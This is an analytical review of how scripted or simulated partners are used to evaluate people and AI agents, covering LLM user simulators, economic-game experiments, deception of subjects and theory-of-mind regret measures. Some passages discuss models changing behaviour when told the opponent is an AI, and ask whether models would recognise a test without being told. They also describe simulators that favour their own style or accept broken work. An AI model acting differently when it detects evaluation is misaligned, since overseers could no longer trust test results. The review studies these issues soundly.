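Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested 31 models as the customer, and most of the general-purpose ones made the agent look better than it did with people, an effect they call "easy mode". When GPT-4o was the customer, 49% of its messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15% of people's messages. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, against 29% of people's.

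Conversations from two tasks show how simulated customers can differ from real ones. In one, the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human customer types only those, runs into an error, later can't say which order is the right one, and needs eight turns to finish. The simulated customer answers in full sentences and finishes in three. In the other task, the agent opens the wrong booking. The human customer repeats that it is the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologises and suggests something else the agent could do.

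Telling a simulator to act more like a person can make it less lifelike overall. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration, then ran it on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and an overall index of resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

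Conversations with simulated users also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user was mainly responsible for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. The agent was responsible for about a quarter of the failures with people and about half of those with simulated users. A developer who saw only the failures with simulated users would probably spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping customers who misunderstand or leave things out.

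The same study suggests that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and some moderate ones too easy, though its method may explain part of this. The experimenters grouped tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. On tasks where all five runs had failed, the agent succeeded with people 31% of the time. But a task that the agent normally completes one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so more simulated runs would probably have produced some successes too. This effect cannot explain why the agent succeeded with only 39% of people on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, since chance would tend to push the rate for these tasks up towards the 68% average for all retail tasks. Still, each level had just three tasks, so one unusual task could make a large difference.

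The agent's success rate also differed between groups of people. It succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulator that matched the average would give the wrong rate for both groups. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 percentage points.

Some differences between simulated and real partners make a test harder. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) paired one simulated user with assistants that replied in different styles. The simulated user completed 92.8% of workflows correctly when the assistant restated what it had just tried, but only 62.8% when the assistant reported only success or failure. In the second case, the simulator lost track of its own attempts, so the score partly measured its memory. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulated users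 wrote messages about as long as people's but sent them far more often, while people mostly worked in silence.

### Whether AI systems keep their ranking

A simulator that produces inaccurate success rates may still rank AI systems correctly. The two tau-bench studies cannot show whether this is so, because the people in each study interacted with only one agent.

Zhu and colleagues ranked 15 models in EIBench with two simulators, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also collected more than 4,000 judgements from people who talked to two models at a time and chose the better one. When each simulator's score for itself was left out, the rank correlation with people was 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where 1 would mean the same order. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) found a similar correlation of 0.7 between simulated and human ratings of assistants.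 They used 909 human conversations about mathematics and document writing, and gave the simulators profiles of individual users.

These correlations are encouraging, but much of the agreement in EIBench is about which models are weak. The same two small models came last in every ranking. Among the eight models that Qwen3-Max ranked highest, excluding itself, the published ranks correlate with the human ranking at only 0.19. For example, Qwen3-Max ranked Google's Gemini 3 Flash eighth, while people ranked it second. Correlations tend to fall when models are closer in ability, and eight models is a small sample. Even so, someone choosing between leading models would learn little from this simulator.

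Training is a harder test, because a model under training may adapt to one particular simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and used language models to score the conversations. After training with a model that role-played a user, the assistant's score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

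The experimenters then asked 283 people to do writing tasks with two assistants side by side. The participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the original 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. A second assistant had trained with a simulator fine-tuned on messages from real users. Participants preferred it to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the assistant trained with role-play 57.3% of the time. Tests with the role-playing simulator would not have shown this difference between the two trained assistants, which scored 88.5 and 88.7 with it.

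This is good evidence for basing simulators on human data, but the fine-tuned simulator was not fully reliable either. When tested with it, the assistant trained with role-play scored 12 points higher than the original, an improvement that people did not notice. Some of the error may come from the judges rather than the simulators, and the writing tasks covered a narrower range than the simulated conversations.

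Fine-tuning also seems to help only in settings like the one the data came from. UserLM-8B, another model trained on real users' chat messages, did poorly when playing the customer in tau-bench and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. This supports Holleman and colleagues' demand that researchers name the setting they mean, since a model that can imitate someone asking a chatbot for help with an essay may still be poor at imitating someone returning an air purifier.

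Imperfect simulators can be useful for training. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant learned strategies with simulated users that also worked with people, even though people answered fewer of its questions. The simulation had not been designed to capture this difference.

Looking human is a poor guide to whether a simulator is good enough. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real and simulated users of coding agents and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to chance. But a simulated user can sound natural and still approve broken software. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave simulators ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping early or favouring one agent. They applied three existing sets of checks,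 which caught six, five and six of the faults. All three missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranking. Their combined scores were also higher for simulators that accepted broken work than for normal ones.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues proposed new checks that caught all ten faults, which is less impressive because they also chose the faults. When they applied these checks to six simulators, the simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users.

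### What is lost without a fixed policy

When a program copies the other player's last move 80% of the time, the experimenter can calculate that cooperation is the better strategy. Replayed choices allow similar calculations because the choices are on file. With a simulated user, the experimenter can only try a strategy many times and count the successes. Estimating a success rate of about 65% to within three percentage points takes roughly 970 conversations for each strategy, and the number of possible strategies is practically endless. The experimenter can therefore say that one agent did better than another, but not how close either came to the best possible result. When an agent fails, it may be unclear whether any agent could have succeeded with that user.

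Results also shift when the simulating model changes. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with the same agent and four different models as the customer:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

A nine-point gap could easily reverse the ranking of two agents if different models had played their customers. Experimenters may also be unable to rerun an old test. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, which appeared in the original tau-bench paper, but the model was no longer available. By contrast, a tit-for-tat program from the 1970s would still make the same moves today.

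Another risk is that a model does well with a partner that resembles it, as the Overcooked agents did with their copies. In EIBench, Qwen3-Max ranked third when it simulated the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max. People ranked Qwen3-Max eighth and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ninth. But the simulator in EIBench also does the scoring, so each model may have given high marks to its own style. In tau-bench, where the result depends partly on the state of the database, GPT-4o did worse with GPT-4o as the customer than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so resemblance does not always help.

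Experimenters can reduce this bias by using several simulators from different companies and excluding each one's rating of itself. But simulators can agree with each other and still differ from people. The two simulators in EIBench produced similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and both put Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, while people put it fourth. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking.

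## Does behaviour change when the partner is known or suspected to be artificial?

Someone who plays differently with a program than with a person may be responding to how the program plays or to knowing it is a program. Many experiments change both at once. March concludes from the 90 experiments with programmed players that people act more selfishly and more rationally with programs than with other people. But about half of those experiments used programs that followed an equilibrium strategy, which people often fail to do. March also left out papers that deceived subjects, so in nearly all of the 90 the subjects knew they were facing a program. To isolate the effect of that knowledge, an experimenter has to keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only what the subject believes about the partner.

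### When the partner's behaviour changes but the belief does not

People respond to changes in a partner's behaviour even when nobody tells them about the change. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2002) describes a 1961 study by Bernhardt Lieberman in which subjects played a zero-sum game 200 times against the experimenter. For the first 100 rounds the experimenter played the minimax strategy, against which every reply earned the same on average. The experimenter then switched, without telling the subjects, to choosing each of two moves half the time, which made one reply more profitable than the other. Subjects chose the profitable reply about 20% of the time just after the switch and about 70% by the end.

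In Shachat and Swarthout's experiment, pairs of people played each other for 23 rounds, and from round 24 each of them played a learning algorithm instead. The algorithms held back their moves until both people had chosen, so that the timing would not give them away. Shachat and Swarthout concluded that people's play did not vary significantly with the type of opponent. This suggests only that these algorithms played enough like people to get similar play in return. Because the subjects did not know about the switch, the experiment did not test how people treat an opponent they believe to be a machine.

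Of six comparisons between play with people and play with an algorithm, two showed a significant difference and a third just missed the usual threshold for significance. Both significant differences came from the same role in the same game. The human pairs in that game had played with cards at a table, while the people who met algorithms played on computers, so the change in procedure may have caused the differences.

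In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. March recounts an experiment in which Winter and Zamir (2005) let people play this game with each other for several rounds, then introduced programs that made low, moderately low or fair offers. People's behaviour moved towards that of the programs whether or not the experimenters had revealed that programs were present.

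### When only the label changes

Belief about the partner can also have a large effect by itself. Katz and Kraus (2008), in *How Automated Agents Treat Humans and Other Automated Agents*, studied 147 computer science students with Colored Trails, a board game in which players need chips of the right colours to reach a goal. Seventy-two of the students played online with the same greedy program, which accepted chips but never gave any. Each student held two chips that the program needed to reach its goal, which was worth 200 points to the program. A student who gave them away lost 30 points but received 90% of the partner's score, so the gift left the student about 150 points better off.

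Of the 36 students who knew that their partner was a program, 24 gave it the chips, compared with 12 of the 36 who believed it was a person. Students were more generous to the program, but the generous choice was also the profitable one, so this result supports the second half of March's conclusion better than the first. Many students seem to have given up points to avoid rewarding a greedy person. Katz and Kraus compare this with an earlier ultimatum game in which people rejected offers of $1 or $2 out of $10 more often when they came from a person than from a computer.

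The other 75 students wrote programs to play on their behalf. Of the programs written to face another program, 57% gave the chips away, compared with 68% of those written to face a person, a difference that was not significant. Katz and Kraus suggest that students at home had time to think, or felt less angry when a program negotiated for them. However, about 24% of the programs written for artificial opponents would break some agreements, compared with 5% of those written for people.

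In other experiments, the label changed feelings as well as choices. In an auction that March describes, Teubner and colleagues (2015) used programs that repeated the bids of earlier human subjects. People who knew they were bidding against programs showed less arousal and bid less, and their arousal was less closely related to their bids. McCabe and colleagues (2001) studied a trust game, in which one player can hand money to another, hoping to get more back. People who cooperated with other people behaved differently, and showed different brain activity, when they played with programs. Those who did not cooperate with people did not change in these ways, so an average over everyone would understate how much the cooperative players changed.

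The mere possibility of meeting a program can change how people behave. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), also in March's review, ran two asset markets with only human traders. They told traders in one market that everyone was human and left traders in the other unsure. Price bubbles and volatility were smaller in the market where traders were unsure. Since neither market contained a program, the difference must have begun with the traders' expectations. It may then have grown as traders saw each other behaving more calmly.

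### A computer, a person and a roulette wheel

People do not always behave differently when told that their partner is a computer. Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues (2023), in *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, had 41 men play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of three supposed opponents, a person, a computer and a roulette wheel. The same algorithm played all three. The men cooperated about equally often with the supposed person and the computer, and about 40% more often with either than with the wheel.

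The study was small, and the difference of 3% between the person and the computer has a margin of error of roughly 15% either way. It could have missed a modest effect, but not one as large as the doubling in Colored Trails. The men always played the supposed person first, so changes in how they played over time could have hidden a difference. Cogoni and colleagues report mixed results from earlier experiments with a similar algorithm. In one, after a round of mutual cooperation, people cooperated again 89% of the time with a person and 80% with a computer. In another there was no difference.

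The payoffs suggest why the wheel was treated as the odd one out. The men moved first in every round, and the algorithm then returned cooperation 67% of the time and defection 90% of the time. Mutual cooperation paid each player €2 and mutual defection €1, while a lone defector got €3 and a lone cooperator nothing. Apart from some early rounds with fixed replies, the average earnings were therefore

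cooperating: 0.67 × 2 + 0.33 × 0 = €1.34

defecting: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 3 = €1.20

Cooperation paid slightly better against an opponent that responded in this way. But a real roulette wheel's results don't depend on what a player does, so defecting against it earns €1 more whatever the result. A man therefore had good reason to cooperate more with the computer if he thought that it might respond to his choices and the wheel could not. The men may have seen the computer as human-like, as Cogoni and colleagues suggest, but a belief that it would respond would be enough to explain why they cooperated more with it.

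### What people believe when they believe a partner is artificial

These results are easier to reconcile if "artificial" stands for several beliefs, each of which matters only in some games. One is that nobody will benefit from the program's earnings. March cites a public goods experiment in which contributions rose when some people received a program's earnings, which suggests that the subjects cared more about who was paid than about who was playing. Another belief is that the program will play well. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment, played for real money, in which people treated language models differently from other people. As its title indicates, people expected the models to be cooperative as well as rational, so experience with older programs may be a poor guide to what people now expect.

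| Belief about a program | Where it probably matters |
|---|---|
| Nobody gains from its earnings | Games where one player can give to another |
| Its greed is not an insult | Unfair offers and one-sided exchanges |
| It will act rationally | Markets, where traders worry about other traders' mistakes |
| It will not react to the subject's moves | Repeated games, where cooperation may be returned |

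Telling subjects that their partner is a computer does not settle what they believe about it, because some will imagine a calculator and others something close to a person. A critic who says that people behave differently with machines therefore has to say which belief causes the difference and whether subjects in the test in question hold it.

### Whether people still reason about minds

A more specific risk in tests of theory of mind is that people stop thinking about what a partner knows or wants once they regard it as a machine. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) examined this in *The Social Bayesian Brain* by presenting the same programs in two ways. In one, participants played hide-and-seek, guessing whether their opponent was behind a wall or a tree. In the other, they chose between two slot machines, only one of which would pay out.

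Each participant played 60 rounds with each of four programs in each version. One program chose at random but picked one option 65% of the time. Another tracked how often the participant chose each option. The other two modelled how the participant might be predicting them. The 26 people included in the analysis won slightly more often than they lost at hide-and-seek and lost slightly more often than they won at the slot machines.

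Devaine and colleagues conclude that people could not have made sense of the programs' behaviour without assuming there was a mind behind it. Participants' choices support this to some extent. They tended to repeat their own last choice and to pick whichever option had just won when playing the slot machines. They did this less at hide-and-seek, where their play also came closer to the best reply to each program.

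The effect was small, however. Wins minus losses averaged +1.79 at hide-and-seek and -1.28 at the slot machines, or about 30.9 and 29.4 wins in 60 rounds. Everyone also played hide-and-seek first and did other tasks before the slot machines, so some may have been tired by then. Devaine and colleagues point out that people scored equally in both versions against the random program, which should not have happened if they were merely tired or bored. This is reasonable, but the experiment found no significant evidence that the effect of the presentation differed between programs.

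Participants who chose between slot machines had no reason to think that anything was trying to outguess them, whereas someone who knows that an opponent is an adaptive program may well consider what it will do next. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people reason differently when they think they have an opponent, but much weaker evidence that they would stop reasoning about an opponent they knew to be a program.

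### How many subjects see through the deception

Experimenters cannot be sure that they have hidden what a partner is. In the studies that Kuhlen and Brennan review, the share of subjects who said they had recognised a confederate ranged from none to nearly half. The highest figure comes from a language experiment in which Barr and Keysar (2002) offered subjects money for correctly guessing what their partner was, and 47% said a confederate. Barr and Keysar found no systematic difference between these subjects and the rest, so they analysed everyone together.

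This is weaker evidence than it seems that suspicion does no harm. Offering money encourages people to guess even if they suspected nothing during the task, and 47% is close to chance. If many subjects were guessing, the two groups may have held similar beliefs during the task, and their data would then look alike even if belief had a large effect.

In a repeat of Asch's conformity experiment by Stricker and colleagues (1967), between 39% and 61% of subjects correctly guessed the purpose of the procedure. Subjects have little reason to go along with a group they know is giving wrong answers on purpose. Knowing that a speaker works for the laboratory is less damaging, because subjects still have to work out which object the speaker means. A later study by Stricker and colleagues found that subjects who doubted a confederate could behave quite differently from those who did not.

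Experimenters often exclude subjects who suspect that their partners are scripted, which can bias the results. If half the subjects in a conformity experiment are excluded for this reason, the remaining half may be unusually trusting, and trusting people may also conform more. The experiment would then overestimate how much people in general conform.

### Telling subjects or deceiving them

The experimenter therefore has to choose between telling subjects that the partner is a program, which may change how they behave, and telling them that it is a person, which is a lie they may not believe.

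Economists mostly tell subjects that the partner is programmed and accept that this may change their behaviour. They motivate subjects with payments, which work only if subjects trust the instructions. If a laboratory misleads its subjects, later subjects may look for tricks. Economists also often use a programmed player to remove doubt about what the partner will do, and disclosure helps with this. Psychologists more often deceive subjects and explain the deception afterwards. In a conformity experiment, the subjects' false belief about their partners is part of the treatment, and the study would be pointless without it. Kuhlen and Brennan consider deception crucial in such cases but often unnecessary in studies of ordinary conversation.

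Some experimenters try neither to lie about the partner nor to reveal that it is artificial. The Paris laboratory that hosted the hide-and-seek experiment forbids deceptive instructions, so Devaine and colleagues never said that participants were playing one another. Instead, they seated a group in the same room and said that each person would play "against four different players". Participants expressed no suspicion afterwards, so they apparently believed, as the experimenters intended, that they were playing one another.

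Farjam and Kirchkamp's solution seems more honest, because they left traders unsure whether programs were present and the traders had good reason to be unsure. But traders given the same instructions may have made very different guesses about their odds of meeting a program. An experimenter can reduce this variation by announcing the odds, as Andreoni and Miller did with their tit-for-tat programs.

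Whether it is realistic to tell participants that their partner is artificial also depends on the setting to which the results should apply. March notes that by 2019 international guidelines commonly called for people to be told whenever they are dealing with an AI system. Disclosure is therefore the realistic condition for a study of how customers treat a company's declared chatbot, but not for one that uses a program to stand in for a friend or colleague.

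### What the MindGames players could have guessed

Moore and colleagues did not tell players that the target was a program until the games were over, but its stock reply partly revealed this. The reply describes the target as "a perfectly rational agent" and says it will choose the best proposal given what it knows, repeat what it learns, and "answer questions about what I know or like". A player who read this carefully would learn that the target was probably a program and how to approach it.

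The program sent the message only in reply to remarks such as small talk or arguments about values, so only some players saw it, and it gave extra help to some of those who were using the wrong approach. The players who saw it and those who did not had played differently from the start, so comparing the two groups would not show the effect of knowing that the partner was artificial.

Moore and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a winning player opened by calling the program "dear". Three messages later the player typed "Hello?" and received the stock reply. The player then carried on much as one would with a person, remarking that "we both are in agreement" and asking whether they could settle on a proposal. The player may still have thought the target was human, or people may just be used to being polite to machines.

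The overall effect on the human scores is unclear. The hint about asking questions would have raised them, but it was also available to the language models. Suspicion might have lowered them if it made people think less about the target's wishes, though the hide-and-seek experiment suggests this effect would be small. The simplest remedy would be to run the same program with two groups, tell only one that it is a program, and show neither the description of the stock reply.

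In the later MindGames experiments, human targets did not know whether a person or o3 was trying to persuade them, but some may have guessed which from the writing. If people give more or less weight to arguments they think a machine wrote, o3's success reflects those guesses as well as its arguments.

### Language models and the identity of their opponents

Language models can also change their play when a prompt names a different kind of opponent. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave 28 models a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If they all guess 33, the best guess is about 22, and if all players continue this reasoning indefinitely, they pick 0. Each model answered 50 times for each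 of three descriptions of its opponents: humans, other AI models, and AI models like itself.

Twenty-one of the 28 models guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. Most of the others were older or smaller, and some gave the same answer every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, typically guessed 50 whatever the prompt said about its opponents.

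Kim interprets this strong pattern as self-awareness, but it does not establish that. A model could give the same answers if it had learned from text that people tend to guess in the twenties and thirties, that perfectly rational players guess 0, and that writers often describe AI as rational. The paper also prints prompts that mention "AI models" but later describes them as mentioning "advanced AI models", and the word "advanced" would itself suggest strong reasoning. A guess of 0 was not especially good either. Based on the published figures, the 28 models would have averaged roughly 9 when they thought they were facing other AI models, so a guess of about 6 would have won.

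The models in Kim's study answered a single question about imaginary opponents. Moore and colleagues came closer to testing this with a real scripted partner. In one variant of the hidden condition, they told model persuaders that the target was an automated system and avoided words such as "think" and "believe". OpenAI's o1-preview asked about everything the target knew and valued in more games than it did without these changes. But this variant also used different scenarios and had only 20 games per model, so the automated label may not have caused the difference.

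In both studies the prompt identified the opponent, so neither shows whether a model would recognise a scripted partner, or a test, without being told. Two of o3's MindGames conversations with the program suggest different answers. In the game where it praised speed and trust to a target that disliked both, o3 began assigning values of +1 and -1 to the effects after several formulaic replies, and it ended by writing out a sum for each proposal. In the other, o3 received the stock reply and kept arguing about guard-rails. The two games were in different conditions, and two conversations are far too few to show a habit. An experimenter could easily run a direct test by using the same program hundreds of times and changing only one sentence of the prompt, to say that the target is a person, to say that it is a program, or to leave the question open.

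## What does a score against a fixed policy show about social reasoning?

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player faces an opponent that always plays rock. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss -1. Playing paper earns 1 point every round, the highest possible score. A player who chooses at random wins, ties and loses equally often, and so averages 0 points a round, 1 less than the maximum.

This shortfall is called regret. If r*(t) is what the best response would have earned in round t and r(t) is what the player did earn, then over T rounds

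Regret = [r*(1) - r(1)] + [r*(2) - r(2)] + ... + [r*(T) - r(T)].

Experimenters can calculate regret only if they know the best response, which they can work out for a fixed policy but not for a live person or a simulated user. A regret near zero means that the player adapted almost perfectly to this partner, but it doesn't show how.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of theory of mind in language models are "broken" because they measure only what the paper calls literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone else will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that person, and it is measured by regret. Experimenters usually assume that a human who can predict a partner will act on the prediction. Riemer and colleagues came to doubt that this holds for language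 models when they saw some play rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always chose rock. The models soon predicted rock but kept choosing all three moves about equally often.

In the full experiment, each partner repeated one randomly chosen move for 100 rounds. To measure prediction, the experimenters showed the model the record of play and checked which next move by the partner it considered most probable. They also calculated the regret of an imaginary player who always made the best reply to the model's predictions. These are some of the results, with regret per round:

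| Player | Moves predicted | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly all of its partner's moves but did about as badly as a random player. Mixtral lost about half of the points it could have won. The third model, a smaller one trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, played almost perfectly but predicted fewer than two thirds of its partner's moves.

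The distilled model's performance varied with both the partner and the game. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 10, its regret was 0.12 a round against partners that repeated one move, but 4.79 against partners that followed a "tit-for-tat style" rule, even though it predicted 89% of those partners' moves. In a game where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, its regret against tit-for-tat style partners was only 0.05. A tester who had tried only one of these combinations could have judged the model very good or very bad, depending on which one they chose.

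Choosing at random is the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, and some game theorists would defend it because it protects a player against any opponent, including one that plays rock for a while to set a trap. Riemer and colleagues reply that this caution makes sense against ideal opponents, but that people and most programs are not ideal. Random play also gives up the points a player could win against an opponent that keeps playing rock. A player who switches to paper after ten rocks can switch back as soon as the opponent changes, and would lose only a few points to a trap.

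These failures may have nothing to do with partners. In one version, the experimenters told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play, so it only needed to pick the reply with the highest payoff. Its regret was still 0.24 a round in rock-paper-scissors and 0.84 in the prisoner's dilemma. The table-based learner did better in both games without knowing either the partner's next move or the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, Llama 3 did much better when the prompt left out either the payoffs or the history of play. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to reasoning over long prompts. This seems right, and it means high regret can come from trouble reading a table, which few people would call a lack of social understanding.

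### Newer models and partners without a script

The models in those experiments date from 2023 to early 2025. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven later or stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models, on a similar distinction. Teams of two to four agents do chores in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can send only a few messages and cannot enter certain rooms. The functional score is how often the team completes the physical task. The literal score comes from questions at the end about what another agent knows.

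The best-known result is that no model completed any of the hard tasks in all three attempts, while the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly. But the 0% counts only tasks completed three times out of three, and the 45% is an average over single attempts. Averaging the published scores of the seven models in the same way for both measures gives a different picture:

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
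|---|---|---|
| Task completed, average attempt | 19% | 5% |
| Belief questions correct, average attempt | 19% | 45% |
| Task completed in all three attempts | 6% | 0% |
| Belief questions correct in all three attempts | 6% | 16% |

The gap is large on the hard tasks and absent on the standard ones, where both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering. The way the hard tasks were produced probably widened the gap. A program wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that earlier models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This selects for tasks that are hard to complete, but not for hard belief questions. The belief questions in the hard set even seem to have been easier, since scores on them more than doubled.

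The failures are still informative. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone saw all the private information, so moving around the house was not the main obstacle. They also read the records of 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination. In one failure, an agent knows which cabinet a picture frame belongs on but spends its first turns on other jobs. A second agent guesses wrong and gives its guess to a third, which puts the frame on the wrong cabinet on turn 10. The first agent doesn't name the right cabinet until turn 16, too late for the team to move the frame.

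The partners in EnactToM are language-model agents that act freely rather than following a fixed policy, so the score measures the team. If one agent speaks too late and the other guesses instead of asking, it is hard to say which one failed. With a scripted teammate that always asked for what it needed, the experimenters could count how often the first agent gave a useful answer. They could also work out the best response to that teammate and measure how far the agent fell short of it.

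### Succeeding without thinking about minds

The table-based learner in Riemer and colleagues' experiment keeps a number for each move it could make after each possible previous round. The numbers start high, so it tries every move before settling on whatever has scored best. Its regret of 0.083 a round adds up to about 8 points over 100 rounds, roughly what it would lose by trying out a few moves early on. Nothing in the table represents a belief or a desire, and the learner would use the same method on a slot machine.

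Riemer and colleagues accept this. They define theory of mind by the problem it solves, and don't think it matters whether the player has an explicit model of the partner. This is sensible for someone deciding whether an AI system is ready to work with people. But it means that low regret is not evidence of planning theory of mind as Moore and colleagues define it, which requires a causal model of the partner.

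People can also find a program's weaknesses without thinking of it as a mind. In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2005), 681 people each played 40 rounds against one of five learning algorithms. Each player ran a firm and chose how much to produce. For each unit, a firm earned 108 minus the total output of both firms. In equilibrium, each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296. Subjects knew the other firm was run by a program, but not what rule it followed.

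One of the programs always made the best reply to the subject's previous output, which is half of the difference between 108 and that output. A subject who stubbornly produces 54 units pushes the program down to 27 and earns 1,458 a round. One subject found something better, a cycle of four outputs. Ignoring small random variations in the program's output, it works like this:

| Subject's output | Program's output | Subject's profit |
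|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | -108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The subject floods the market in the first round, which drives the program out in the second, and then makes good profits while the program recovers. The subject averages 1,520 a round, and the best possible cycle of this kind earns 1,522. The subject commented "tried to trick him" and, after a later game, "tricked him". The subject may have imagined a gullible competitor, or may just have found this a natural way to talk. The cycle requires only a good idea of how the program's output responds to the subject's own.

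Subjects earned more than four of the five algorithms. The fifth copied whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. Against this algorithm, subjects earned less than half as much as they did against the three easiest opponents, and on average less than the algorithm itself. Their earnings fell because there was much less to exploit, not because they had become worse players.

The highest score in the experiment, 2,117 a round, came from luck. The subject's opponent, an algorithm that repeats whatever has earned it high profits, happened to settle at an output of about 10 units, so the subject only had to make a reasonable reply. People playing the best-reply program for the first time earned slightly less than 1,296 on average, over 220 less than the best cycle would have earned them, although they usually earned more than the program did. Earning more than a partner is therefore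 a much lower standard than finding the best response to it.

Simple rules can also account for a lot of what people do. In *Humans versus computer algorithms in repeated mixed strategy games*, Spiliopoulos (2008) had subjects play 100 rounds against each of three programs designed to exploit common habits. One such habit is "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating a move after a win and changing it after a loss. This rule requires remembering only the last round, yet it predicted people's choices at least as well as more complicated models of learning.

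However, subjects largely stopped using win-stay, lose-shift against the program that punished it, and they chose more randomly against programs that could detect longer patterns. They evidently weren't just following one fixed rule. They may have realised that the opponent was predicting them, or they may have noticed that they were losing and tried something else. The score alone doesn't show which. Devaine and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiment came closer to separating these explanations, because subjects played differently against the same programs when they thought they were choosing between slot machines.

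### Which successes are harder to explain away

A test demands more adaptation if the best response to one partner does badly against another. Riemer and colleagues propose measuring this directly: draw two partners at random, find the best response to the first, and calculate its regret against the second. Take rock-paper-scissors with partners that each repeat one move. Paper, the best response to rock, has a regret of 0 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors, where it loses a point instead of winning one. The average is

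(0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 point a round.

If a test has only one partner, the same response is always best and the figure is 0. A player could then get a perfect score by memorising that response.

MindGames is somewhere in between. A single procedure would win all 100 versions, though no fixed set of disclosures would. The procedure is to ask what the target values and what it knows, work out which two facts to reveal, and reveal only those. A model could learn this from published conversations, and a person could have learned most of it by working in sales.

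A high score in the hidden condition is still better evidence of social reasoning than a low regret over 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. A persuader has only one conversation with each target, so the trial and error that works for the table-based learner is of little use. An experimenter could test whether a successful persuader understands why the procedure works by changing the target's policy without warning. For example, the new target might answer questions about its knowledge but refuse to discuss its values. A persuader who understands that choices depend on both knowledge and values could try to infer the values from which proposals the target prefers, while one who has only memorised the procedure would probably be stuck.

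### Apparent depth depends on the opponent

An unsuitable opponent can also make good reasoning look bad. In *What do you think I think you think?* (2002), the psychologists Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang studied how far people reason about other people's reasoning. Their games had the following structure, though the payoffs here are invented:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject earns | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
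| Opponent earns | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The game begins at A, where the subject can end it or move to B. At B, the opponent can end it or move to C. At C, the subject can end it or move to D.

If the game reaches C, the subject will move to D, because 4 is more than 2. A short-sighted opponent doesn't anticipate this. At B it compares its 3 with the 4 at C and moves on, so the subject ends up with 4. A far-sighted opponent sees that moving to C would lead to D, where it earns only 1, so it stays at B and the subject gets 1. The subject should therefore leave A against the first opponent and stay against the second.

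Hedden and Zhang used both short-sighted and far-sighted programmed opponents. Subjects mostly began by assuming that the opponent was short-sighted. Those who played the far-sighted program gradually learned to expect it to think ahead, while those who played the short-sighted one had no reason to change their assumption. An experimenter who had used only the short-sighted program might have concluded that people reason no further than one step, even though playing against that program required only one step.

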